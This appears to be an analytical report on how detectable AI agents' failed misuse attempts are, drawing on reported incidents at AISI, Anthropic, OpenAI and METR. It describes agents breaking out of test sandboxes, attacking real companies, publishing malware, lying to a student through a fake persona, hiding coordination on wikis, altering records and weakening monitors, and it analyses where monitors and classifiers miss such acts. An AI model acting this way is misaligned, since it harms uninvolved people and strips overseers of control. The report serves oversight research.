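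A misuser can also hide by using an honest customer's stolen API key, a code that lets a program use a model and charges the use to the key's owner. Anthropic found a French-speaking activist who ran a hacking campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, mixing his traffic with that of their owners. Members of a criminal group used another stolen key for about three weeks. If a company closes the account, the owner loses access too, and the thief moves on to another key.

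Monitoring is weaker against someone who can get a new account after each ban. Suppose he makes ten tries a day, each with a 1% chance of success and a 10% risk of a ban, and needs three days to replace a banned account. About ten bans would stretch a hundred tries from ten days to forty, but his chance of at least one success would still be 63%. An agent with the same odds on each try would have a 9% chance of succeeding if the company withdrew its model the first time it was caught.

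A human misuser who is banned can register again under a new name, even if the company recognised exactly what he was doing. Returning takes time and money, and the company may recognise his habits. An arrest would stop him more effectively, and both Anthropic and OpenAI pass information to the authorities, but police have little power over people who work for a foreign government. A withdrawn AI model cannot return this way, though a thief who had copied its weights could still run it.

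### Telling a success from a failure

Privacy helps a human misuser little if he can't tell which of his outputs work, because he has to test them on real targets. Suppose he has 100 outputs, exactly one works, and he tries them in random order. If each failed try carries a 5% risk of detection, he has about a 20% chance of finding the working output before he is caught. If he can first run a rough private test that removes nine in ten of the useless outputs, about ten useless ones remain and his chance rises to 78%.

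Software is often easy to test in private. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Anyone can install the same version of Firefox on a spare computer and test an exploit there, so failed attempts need never reach a victim.

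Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese-speaking group that worked this way on security and network products. Claude wrote attack code, the group's software tested it on copies of the products in a lab, and the cycle repeated until something worked. With one of these workflows, the group found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. The products' makers saw none of the failed versions, though Anthropic could have, because the group was using its model. A Russian espionage group similarly tested its malware against security products and rebuilt whatever the products detected.

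Many misusers ask for help with work they can test at least partly in private. Of the 832 accounts that Anthropic studied, 67% had used Claude to prepare for an attack, for instance by writing malware. Only 6.5% had used it to move around inside a network they had already entered, where a mistake could alert the owner.

Even in hacking, some results have to be checked against the victim's systems. During the espionage campaign, Claude sometimes reported that it had obtained login details that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic says the operators had to validate every claimed result carefully. In one example, a person spent only two to ten minutes reviewing work that had taken Claude one to four hours. But the sure way to test a stolen password is to log in with it, and a failed login goes into the victim's records.

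Fraud and propaganda are even harder to test privately, because they have to work on people. One advertising company used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, most of which attracted hardly any readers. The company could have checked the grammar beforehand, but it could hardly have known how the public would respond. The makers of a network of deceptive dating apps used Claude to play thousands of invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. Their software tracked which users had begun to suspect a machine, and each of these failed attempts left someone who could complain.

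Testing a biological or chemical weapon usually requires a laboratory. A person at home can compare a model's answer with textbooks or ask another model, but both methods can miss a critical error. A proper test takes equipment, materials and skill. It can injure him, and it may involve suppliers or colleagues who wonder what he is doing. The ninety-nine bad outputs are therefore hard to rule out even if nobody else learns of them.

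### What a few successes in ten are worth

AISI has measured how often models complete a long break-in on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps, from first exploration to full control, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

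According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Mythos Preview finished the network in six of ten attempts in AISI's later tests, in May 2026. With so few attempts, chance could explain a good part of the rise from the earlier three. The same article reports that Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the network in two of ten.

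At GPT-5.5's 20% success rate, a misuser who can discard failed runs would pay for an average of five runs per success, and ten runs would give him an 89% chance of at least one success. Even at a 10% success rate, ten runs would give him a 65% chance and 22 runs a 90% chance. The lag between closed and open-weight models offers only brief protection. If the lag is also four to seven months for long break-ins, a downloadable model would have matched the May results between September and December 2026.

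A failed run in the simulation wastes only computing time. A real company's network is hard to copy, so a criminal would have to make most of his attempts on the network itself. The seven runs that Mythos Preview failed in the first test must have averaged about 18 steps each, given its overall average of 22. An intruder who had taken 18 steps into a real network would have given its owner many chances to notice him.

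The criminal can, however, spread his failures over many organisations. The French-speaking activist with the stolen keys attacked 42 organisations and got into at least 14. An organisation that kept him out might have found a few odd entries in its logs, but it would have had no way of knowing about the other 41. In a separate campaign, a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days with much the same method. Each victim saw only the attempts on its own systems, whereas a company that keeps all of an agent's attempts in one log can see the whole series.

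Success rates this high also make monitoring agents less effective. If an agent succeeds in 30% of its tries and someone catches it in 10%, it will succeed before anyone catches it three times out of four.

### Aum Shinrikyo's unrecognised attacks

Failures in the physical world can go unrecognised even when other people see or smell them. Between 1990 and 1993, Aum Shinrikyo, a well-funded Japanese religious cult with trained scientists among its members, several times released what it believed were deadly biological agents in and around Tokyo. Nobody is known to have died, and the authorities did not realise that anyone had attempted an attack.

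The cult was poor at judging its own work. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig et al., 2011), a study that drew on interviews with imprisoned members, describes a worker who fell into a tank of what should have been a lethal culture and did not become ill. If the cult had been able to test its products reliably, it might have found out earlier that they were harmless, and then fixed them or turned sooner to something else. Its poor judgement therefore probably protected the public for a time.

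The cult turned to the nerve agent sarin. In late 1993 members tried to kill the leader of a rival religious group with it but poisoned one of their own instead. In June 1994 the cult released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. The police at first suspected a local man who had reported the attack and whose wife was among the victims. In March 1995 the cult attacked the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Police raided the cult's premises two days later.

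Aum is a poor guide to how often failed attacks go unrecognised, because it is famous for eventually succeeding, and a group that the police stop after its first failure is much less well known. Still, the cult failed for years with very little of the privacy that the man at home has. In the summer of 1993, people living near its building in the Kameido district of Tokyo complained of a foul smell from the roof. Officials collected a sample of fluid from the outside of the building but did not know what it was. Members admitted only after the arrests of 1995 that they had been trying to spread anthrax, and laboratory tests on the stored sample later confirmed it.

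## What traces does an agent's failure leave, and who reads them?

The officials in Kameido collected evidence of a failed attack without recognizing it as such. A company that runs AI agents can do the same, although its agents leave far more evidence.

### What a failed attempt leaves behind

Most agents write out their reasoning before they act. This chain of thought is often the most revealing trace, whereas nobody can read a human misuser's thoughts. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. During the attack, one of them wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

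Monitoring an agent's reasoning works best when the task is hard. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the most advanced models at four large AI companies relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks. But this trace may be getting less dependable. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra models could evade the monitors that read their reasoning. Most of the evidence came from tests in which researchers told the models to evade the monitors, and OpenAI thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

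The record of tool use lists the agent's commands and the responses to them, so it shows what the agent did, regardless of what the agent wrote about it. On 8 May 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to online documents, but it had no internet access. OpenAI reports that the agent tried to get out through an internal server that supplied software packages. The attempt failed but left a file on the server.

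Network traffic shows which machines an agent contacted and how much data it moved, but rarely why. In July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems and so discovered that agents in a cybersecurity test had acted against real people and organisations.

Some failures also have side effects. On 4 July 2026, heavy activity by agents brought down the same package server at OpenAI. An outage gets the attention of engineers who would never open an agent's transcript, and in this case they also found an unauthorised account on the server.

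People outside the company may hold the remaining traces. In August 2026 two independent researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, searched the web for signs of unauthorised agents. They found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, where agents had been sharing ways to cheat on tasks and get round restrictions. TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* notes that the researchers had only circumstantial evidence of whose agents these were, such as account names and traffic from a cloud service that OpenAI uses. OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, according to CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard*. TNW says no automated monitoring caught the activity, but it does not explain how OpenAI officials learned of it some weeks before it became public.

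An agent's reasoning, its tool use and its network traffic leave a lasting trace only if someone records them. The operator could keep only the finished work. An outage or an edit to someone else's website happens even if the operator records nothing, but without records, tracing it to a particular agent may take guesswork.

### How a failure goes unnoticed

Software may block an agent's attempt without alerting a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks proposed actions and denies the dangerous ones. Anthropic explains that the agent sees the denial and the reason for it, and can then choose a different action. The user gets a prompt after three denials in a row, so one or two may go unnoticed by any person.

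That leniency makes sense for ordinary programming, where most denials probably concern honest work and stopping every time would make the tool too frustrating to use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stricter classifier, built for the company's test environments, that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Both designs can stop the same action, but ending the task also prevents the agent from trying again, and the alert gives someone a reason to look at its earlier attempts.

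An agent may also look for a way round a restriction, find nothing promising and go back to its assigned work, which may turn out well. Even if the work goes badly, the result may not look suspicious. The spreadsheet task of 8 May was impossible without the missing documents, so an honest agent would have failed it too. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone reacted to the failed attempt at the time. By 26 May, other agents had reached the internet through the same server, partly by using information that agents had left there for one another.

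Other failures resemble ordinary errors or ordinary work. On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. They understood much of the trace, but an agent in a hacking test is supposed to scan networks, so it was easy to underrate the fact that this one was scanning the wrong network.

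One team's knowledge may also not reach the people who can act on it. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not understand what the message board meant. OpenAI now accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

### What a recognised attempt proves

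Even when someone recognises an attempt, they may not be able to tell what the agent was trying to do. In one case from OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, an automated process sent an agent hundreds of requests for the time. The agent began replying with commands, including one to delete a folder of security keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt to take control of whatever was reading the replies. Some readers of the transcript thought instead that the agent was trying to make the questions stop.

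An agent's explanation of its own behaviour can mislead too. Anthropic at first attributed its models' break-ins during cybersecurity tests mostly to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September 2026 the company had decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote.

Its researchers went back to the worst case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. They showed each response that the model had received from other systems to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the responses probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion at only about 1% of its actions.

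The researchers also gave the model stronger evidence that the internet was real and reran it from two points in the incident. It wrote more often that its target might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before. When they added a line stating that the machine was on the public internet, it never went ahead by its original route. Even so, Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

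Investigators can return a model to the same moment as often as they like, change one fact and see what it does, which they can't do with a human suspect. A single recorded failure can therefore yield much more evidence than it originally contained, provided the company kept the whole transcript.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors its internal coding agents. A model, at that time GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads everything an agent saw and did, including its chain of thought. This monitoring covered 99.9% of the internal coding traffic, and OpenAI sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

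Over five months, the system had reviewed tens of millions of trajectories, which are complete records of an agent's work on a task. About 1,000 set off moderate-severity alerts, many because of deliberate tests, and none set off the highest-level alert. Agents had tried to upload files to the public internet and to get around restrictions by calling other versions of themselves. OpenAI had found no sabotage or scheming, and thought the agents were mostly too eager to finish their tasks.

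If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, no more than one trajectory in 20,000 set off a moderate alert. The rate of misbehaviour could be much higher, because the alerts don't include attempts the monitor missed. Suppose 500 of the alerts were genuine. The monitor would have missed about 56 attempts if it detects nine in ten, or 4,500 if it detects one in ten, and OpenAI's published figures would be the same in either case.

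OpenAI had one outside check on its monitor, because employees sometimes reported misbehaviour themselves, and the monitor had flagged everything they reported. This is only mildly reassuring, because employees notice conspicuous misbehaviour, which a monitor is likely to catch too. Planting attempts is a better check because the company knows how many it planted, but it has to count the ones that set off no alert as well as the ones that did.

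The monitor may also share the agent's blind spots if both are copies of the same model, and a scheming model might not report another copy of itself. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this worry and said they reviewed each trajectory several times with different monitors, some running on older models.

The uncovered 0.1% came mostly from unusual or local set-ups. Of 20 million trajectories, 0.1% is 20,000, or twenty times the number of moderate alerts. The 99.9% figure applied only to coding work inside the company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) acknowledged that the company's earlier monitoring had not covered all the training runs and other work in which models used tools. The agents that used the package server as a message board were in training runs and evaluations.

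### The burden of false alarms

A company could miss fewer attempts by having its monitor flag anything slightly odd, but somebody then has to check the alerts. Suppose its agents carry out a million tasks a month, and 100 of those tasks include a forbidden attempt. The monitor flags 90% of the attempts and 1% of the innocent tasks. It produces 90 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. At ten minutes each, checking them takes about 1,700 hours a month, which is full-time work for ten or eleven people. These reviewers may well begin to dismiss alerts without reading them properly.

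Now suppose the company makes the monitor more selective, so that it flags only one innocent task in 10,000 but also only half of the attempts. The monitor then raises 50 true alerts and 100 false ones, which one person can check in 25 hours.

Missing half of the attempts matters much less if the agent has to try many times. If each try has a 1% chance of success and the first catch ends the series, the agent's chance of ever succeeding is 1 in 91 (about 1%) under the sensitive monitor and 1 in 51 (about 2%) under the selective one. If reviewers are too swamped to act on the sensitive monitor's alerts, the selective one is safer. Frequent failures make an agent easier to catch, but not if the monitor never recognises its approach.

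Companies also use one monitor to check the alerts of another. After its incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage picked out 9.2 million that contained signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious. Those incidents involved seven runs, so fewer than one in a million of the transcripts Claude reviewed came from them. A person spending five minutes on each of the 9.2 million transcripts would need about 380 working years.

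OpenAI's newer system for training and testing its strongest models also works in stages. Simple detectors run continuously on the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

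This rule makes a doubtful case count against the agent. It could help a great deal with ambiguous failures, such as the scanning on 27 June. But every false alarm that staff cannot clear up in half an hour will halt legitimate research, so OpenAI can keep the rule only if such alarms are rare. The monitoring already uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

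METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Eighteen came from METR's own tests of models' abilities and 24 from public documents, which METR searched with the help of an AI agent. AI companies shared the other two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and had Claude Opus 4.7 score each case for how far the agent overstepped its task and how much it deceived anyone.

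Twenty-five of the 44 incidents involved both overstepping and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. But none of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its transcript or other logs. METR therefore judged that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents if the companies had applied it.

This judgement supports the idea that agents' failures are much easier to discover than those of a human misuser working in private. But it covers only incidents that somebody had already discovered. METR warns that there may be much more severe ones that companies did not report or catch. An agent that erased its traces would be very unlikely to appear in the catalogue.

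The list also depends on what companies disclose. Twenty-one of the 44 incidents came from Anthropic's published assessments of three of its models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. These counts probably reflect how much each company publishes more than how its models behave.

Failed attempts are especially likely to be missing from the catalogue. In its own tests, METR found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating, and catalogued only the most interesting. It thinks there were probably more attempts that failed. A successful cheat can attract attention because its score is suspiciously good, but a failed one gets a low score, just as an honest failure does. A company that examines only surprisingly good results will therefore miss failed attempts that might have served as a warning.

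The condition "if applied" also matters. METR found that companies' monitoring systems had caught many harmful actions but varied in quality. One of its researchers, playing a misbehaving AI model inside Anthropic, disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The researcher's notes and brainstorming would have revealed the plan almost immediately if they had been monitored too. METR concluded that current models, which plan in a readable chain of thought, would find it very hard to do the same.

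Since then, some agents have tried to alter their own records or have weakened the monitoring of their work. OpenAI found attempts to alter records when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in, but they had not affected the logs that its monitors read. The most recent cases are two incidents from October 2026, covered in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. OpenAI was still trying to work out whether those agents had been overzealous in following instructions or had a tendency to evade monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

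### Anthropic's test on its own incidents

METR was judging what monitoring could have caught. Anthropic published a more direct test in September 2026. It ran several of its monitors over the transcripts of three incidents from its cybersecurity evaluations. The incidents involved Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and an unnamed research model.

The monitors that block escapes from test environments as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Anthropic had built them after learning of incidents like these, so a new kind of attempt would be a harder test.

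The classifiers that stop customers from using Claude for hacking would also have blocked all three incidents. They triggered almost at once, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. When Anthropic ran them on only the models' actions, they still flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, and a single flag is enough to end a session. But Anthropic does not use these classifiers in cybersecurity evaluations, because they would flag the hacking that the evaluations are meant to measure. They work well on these incidents partly because they do not distinguish permitted from forbidden hacking.

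Claude Code's auto mode has to make finer distinctions, and its results varied more across models. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because that transcript looked so much like a normal exercise. When Anthropic reran the models from the point of a denial, Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action and was denied again, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking. Anthropic thinks auto mode would have contained both. Three denials in a row trigger a prompt to the user. If denials fell at random, a model denied 7% of the time would trigger that prompt only about once in every 3,000 actions.

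The monitor that reads transcripts afterwards missed the worst incident. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to classify everything as a simulation. In a session of almost 1,900 actions, that would be about 19 flags, which might not look unusual to a company used to a false alarm rate of around 1%. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

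The research model's reasoning had the opposite effect. The monitor flagged that incident, but probably only because the model had noticed the harm it was causing and written about it in its reasoning. The monitor found nothing to flag in the actions and their results, perhaps because they did not make the harm obvious.

A company that ran the monitor only with the chain of thought included would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, and one that ran it only without the chain of thought would have missed the research model's. The monitor caught Opus 4.7 with the reasoning included, so running it both ways would have flagged all three incidents. Doing so would also have roughly doubled the cost of the review and added a second set of false alarms.

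## How long did unauthorised agents go unnoticed in testing?

Anthropic ran those monitors over its incidents weeks or months after the agents had finished, and nobody at the company knew what the agents were doing while they worked. From what Anthropic and AISI have published about such cases, we estimate that detection took a few days at AISI and at least six months in Anthropic's slowest case.

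Both organisations were running capture-the-flag exercises, which measure how well a model can hack. The agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. In both cases, agents searched for the flag on the real internet and acted against people and companies that had no part in the exercise.

### AISI's alert of 28 July

AISI's *Incident Report* describes how AISI compared two simulated networks, one old and one new. It ran seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability.

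In ten of the runs, an agent did something on the live internet that went beyond the test. AISI catalogued 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July 2026. Most were part of one agent's campaign. Each action is a distinct piece of behaviour that may have taken many commands.

Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. They came from nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run out of 35. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) cautions against using these figures to compare the two models, because AISI's report does not establish that they faced matching conditions.

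*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the main campaign grew out of the agent's failed attempts to get the flag within the rules. Its instructions had also mistakenly ruled out the intended route. The agent then noticed that one of the simulated machines contacted GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It searched GitHub for software that the machine might be using and chose a project whose developers had no connection with the test.

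The agent hid malicious code in a change it proposed to the project. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to contribute to, read the change and posted a public warning. The agent denied everything, then opened a second account under an invented identity and used it to vouch for the code. According to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, Demir told Reuters that he thought the agent was human because it was clearly lying to him.

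The project's maintainer refused the change, but the agent kept trying. The Hacker News reports that it submitted three versions of the malicious code, replacing each one after someone flagged it, and rewrote the record of its changes to hide the earlier versions. It also wrote to the developers under false names. Willison (2026) describes AISI's timeline of the whole sequence, which covers 34.5 hours.

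On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test started reading the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious change. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines involved within an hour of the alert.

The response was quick, but the agents' unauthorised activity had started on 25 July, so it went undetected for between two and three and a half days. The response may not have interrupted the worst run. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), that run ended because it ran out of allotted time after the maintainer had refused again.

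AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation as it ran, and that such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. The alarm came from general monitoring for unusual network traffic, so detection depended on the agent doing something conspicuous. The agent had used Tor in its first attempts to register GitHub accounts. The Hacker News reports that GitHub's sign-up check blocked those attempts and that the agent then found another route that worked.

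It isn't clear whether those failed sign-ups or some later use of Tor set off the alert. If it was the sign-ups, a failure did eventually lead to the agent's detection. But an agent that had taken the other route from the start might have gone unnoticed for longer.

### Why the student's warning did not stop the agent

Demir recognised the malicious code before AISI knew that anything was wrong. He and the maintainer could keep it out of the project, but they couldn't switch off the agent, and they didn't know that it was an agent or who was running it. AISI still hadn't noticed the failed attempt, so the agent could try again.

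AISI found that the agent considered taking on a new identity and continuing, as a human misuser might after having an account closed. It also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials. Later agents found and used these. One agent's unnoticed run therefore gave other runs a head start, which makes them more dangerous than the same number of independent attempts.

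Anthropic later replayed the incident many times from different points, changing the information the model had. In replays that began before the attack, adding a warning to the model's own notes that real people might be harmed cut the chance that it went ahead from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays. According to Infobae, clear evidence that the developers were real raised this to only 5%.

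Anthropic attributes this persistence to momentum, meaning that after several steps of a plan, the model took its own progress notes as proof that the plan was sound. Constantin reports that newer models began the same attack far less often. But for a model like Mythos 5, the replays suggest that an outsider who objects halfway through an attack is very unlikely to persuade it to stop, so someone who can end the run has to find out about the attack.

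The developers' refusal was also a weaker barrier than it may appear. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, but the agent still briefly gained access to that environment.

### Anthropic's search of its old transcripts

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. This prompted Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity evaluations for runs in which Claude had reached the internet. It began the search on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

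In each exercise, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left internet access open without either company knowing. Anthropic informed the three affected organisations on 27 July, though it could reach only two at first. Neither of those two had noticed the intrusion.

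In one incident, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost identical to the fictional target's. In the run that Anthropic studied closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions failing to get the flag from the simulated target before it came across the real company. Over the next 150 or so actions, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and it stopped only when it lost access.

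Inside the company's system, the model found user accounts that earlier intruders in the same kind of exercise seemed to have created. Anthropic suspects that these intruders were other AI agents. If so, they had left traces in the company's records that were still there when the model arrived.

A second incident involved an unnamed research model whose simulated target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model scanned about 9,000 addresses looking for the target and broke into an unrelated company. Roughly 470 actions after it began breaking into its neighbours on the network, it recognised a company name as real, wrote that the company was out of scope and left it alone.

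That decision may have been lucky, because when Anthropic replayed the model from the same moment, it backed away within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The model also recognised in writing that it had been attacking a real company, but this didn't lead anyone to investigate either. Nobody read the statement until Anthropic's search in July.

The fourth incident to come to light was the oldest. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped the command from working, and it tried seven more times over the rest of the run. Meanwhile it got into a third party's machine, collected passwords and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model reached its text limit.

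The agent's eight attempts to quit would have been a good reason to look at the run, even if no one suspected an attack. A simple alert for a failed abort command could have prompted an engineer to read the transcript, perhaps before the model reached anyone else's machine.

Anthropic missed this incident in its July search because it had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR to inspect. Anthropic then widened the search to the 481 million transcripts mentioned earlier, which included training runs, many evaluations unrelated to hacking and the logs of subagents (copies of a model that work on part of a task for another copy).

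### More than 1,300 actions before the first success

In the remaining incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. This incident is the closest we have to a test of the strong claim that someone will catch an unreliable agent before it succeeds. The agent needed many tries to succeed, and the transcript recorded each of them.

The run lasted 1,881 actions. According to Anthropic, the model reached the internet at around action 30, and by action 69 it had decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the repository that most Python software comes from. To publish there it needed an account, and to open an account it needed an email address. Most of the email providers it tried required a phone number.

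From about action 85 to action 300, the agent tried one email provider after another. From 300 to 560, it looked for a phone number and tried several times, without success, to find money to pay for one. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. It published the package at around action 1,400, more than 1,300 actions after deciding to do so.

No one at Anthropic or Irregular was reading the record of the agent's attempts, so failures only slowed it down, as they would have slowed a person misusing a downloaded model in private.

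Early in the run, the model wrote that if the internet were real, publishing the package would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then concluded that it was in a simulation. A reader who saw that passage and checked the internet connection could have stopped the run more than a thousand actions before it harmed anyone.

Even a weak monitor might have caught the agent. If each of the 1,300 actions had carried an independent 1 in 200 chance that someone would recognise the attempt, the agent would have had only about a 1 in 700 chance of reaching publication uncaught. But the chances would not have been independent, because the agent's belief that it was in a simulation ran through most of the transcript, and in Anthropic's later test the same reasoning misled the company's own monitor.

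PyPI's automatic security systems removed the package within an hour of publication, but 15 systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that routinely inspect new packages. One of them leaked its login details, which the agent used to get into the company's database.

Like Demir, PyPI dealt with the malicious code without learning what had produced it. The removal did not lead anyone to Anthropic, and the agent went on to another package, which it was still preparing when its session timed out.

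### How the delays compare

The table shows the time between an agent's unauthorised behaviour and its discovery by the organisation responsible for the run. For Anthropic's incidents, an action is a single step, such as running a command, so the action counts are not comparable with AISI's figure of 19. Anthropic's counts also cover whole runs, including the permitted work at the start.

| Incident | Who found it, and from what trace | Delay | Actions by then | Earlier notice by outsiders |
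|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | AISI's security team, from traffic through Tor | 2 to 3½ days | 19 catalogued actions in 10 runs | A student, within the 34.5-hour sequence |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version), January 2026 | Anthropic, from transcripts missed by its first search | 6 to 8 months | At least 1,576 | None known |
| Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 or later | Anthropic, from its search of transcripts | Up to 16 weeks | 2,074 in one of four runs | None known |
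| Claude Mythos 5, April 2026 or later | Anthropic, from its search of transcripts | Up to 16 weeks | 1,881 | PyPI's software, within an hour of publication |
| Research model, apparently June 2026 | Anthropic, from its search of transcripts | 3 to 8 weeks | 1,329 | None known |

Some of these delays are ranges because Anthropic has not given exact dates. It has said only that the earliest of the first three incidents happened in April, so at least one went unnoticed for 12 weeks or more. The June date for the research model comes from the model's own reasoning, in which it treated June 2026 as the current date.

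Anthropic's three shorter delays depended mostly on when the company decided to look. The search found the incidents within about a day, even though some were much older than others, because the transcripts had contained the evidence all along. If OpenAI's disclosure had come a month later, and nothing else had prompted a search, all three delays would have been a month longer.

If Anthropic had run an equally effective search every week, none of the three incidents would have gone unnoticed for much more than eight days. Finding them that much sooner might have led the company to close the internet connection before later models used it. But weekly searches would rarely have interrupted an attack, since each of the seven runs lasted only 10 to 34 hours. Even a daily search would have come too late for the shorter runs.

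The earlier delay calculation assumed that an agent gets some extra tries between being caught and being stopped. In Anthropic's incidents, nobody caught the agent during the run, so it could keep trying. The runs ended when the agent ran out of time or budget, lost access to its target or stopped on its own.

Even so, its records let Anthropic identify victims who had noticed nothing, work out what each model had done and replay the critical moments. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had also searched about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour. But a search months later can only affect an agent's future actions, and by then the company may already have replaced the model.

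The two outsiders noticed much sooner than the organisations running the agents. PyPI's software took less than an hour, and Demir issued his warning while the agent was still at work. Both were looking at finished malicious code, which is easier to recognise than a plan that is still failing. PyPI did not see the agent's long search for an email address. Each email provider that turned the agent away saw only one refused sign-up, and such refusals happen constantly.

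### How far these delays apply elsewhere

These agents all ran without the filters that normally apply to the models' customers, and Anthropic later found in a test that those filters would have blocked three of its incidents. We therefore can't infer from the delays how long a similar attack would last in a commercial product.

The exercises also made the agents' unauthorised activity look less suspicious than it would in ordinary work, as OpenAI's had when its staff let the scanning of 27 June continue. If an agent doing a company's accounts scanned networks and tried passwords, even a careless reviewer would probably find it odd.

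Other features of these cases suggest that detection could take longer elsewhere. The agents were pursuing the tasks their operators gave them, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its four incidents. The agent in AISI's test deceived the developers on GitHub, but it did not try to break out of its test environment or attack AISI's systems. An agent pursuing its own aim might try harder to hide from the people running it, so a search of transcripts might not find it within a day.

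Like METR's catalogue, these incidents probably under-represent failed attempts, because Anthropic was looking for runs in which the model had got into someone else's system. All four of its incidents included a successful break-in. AISI's main case is better evidence about failed attempts, since the agent never got its code accepted.

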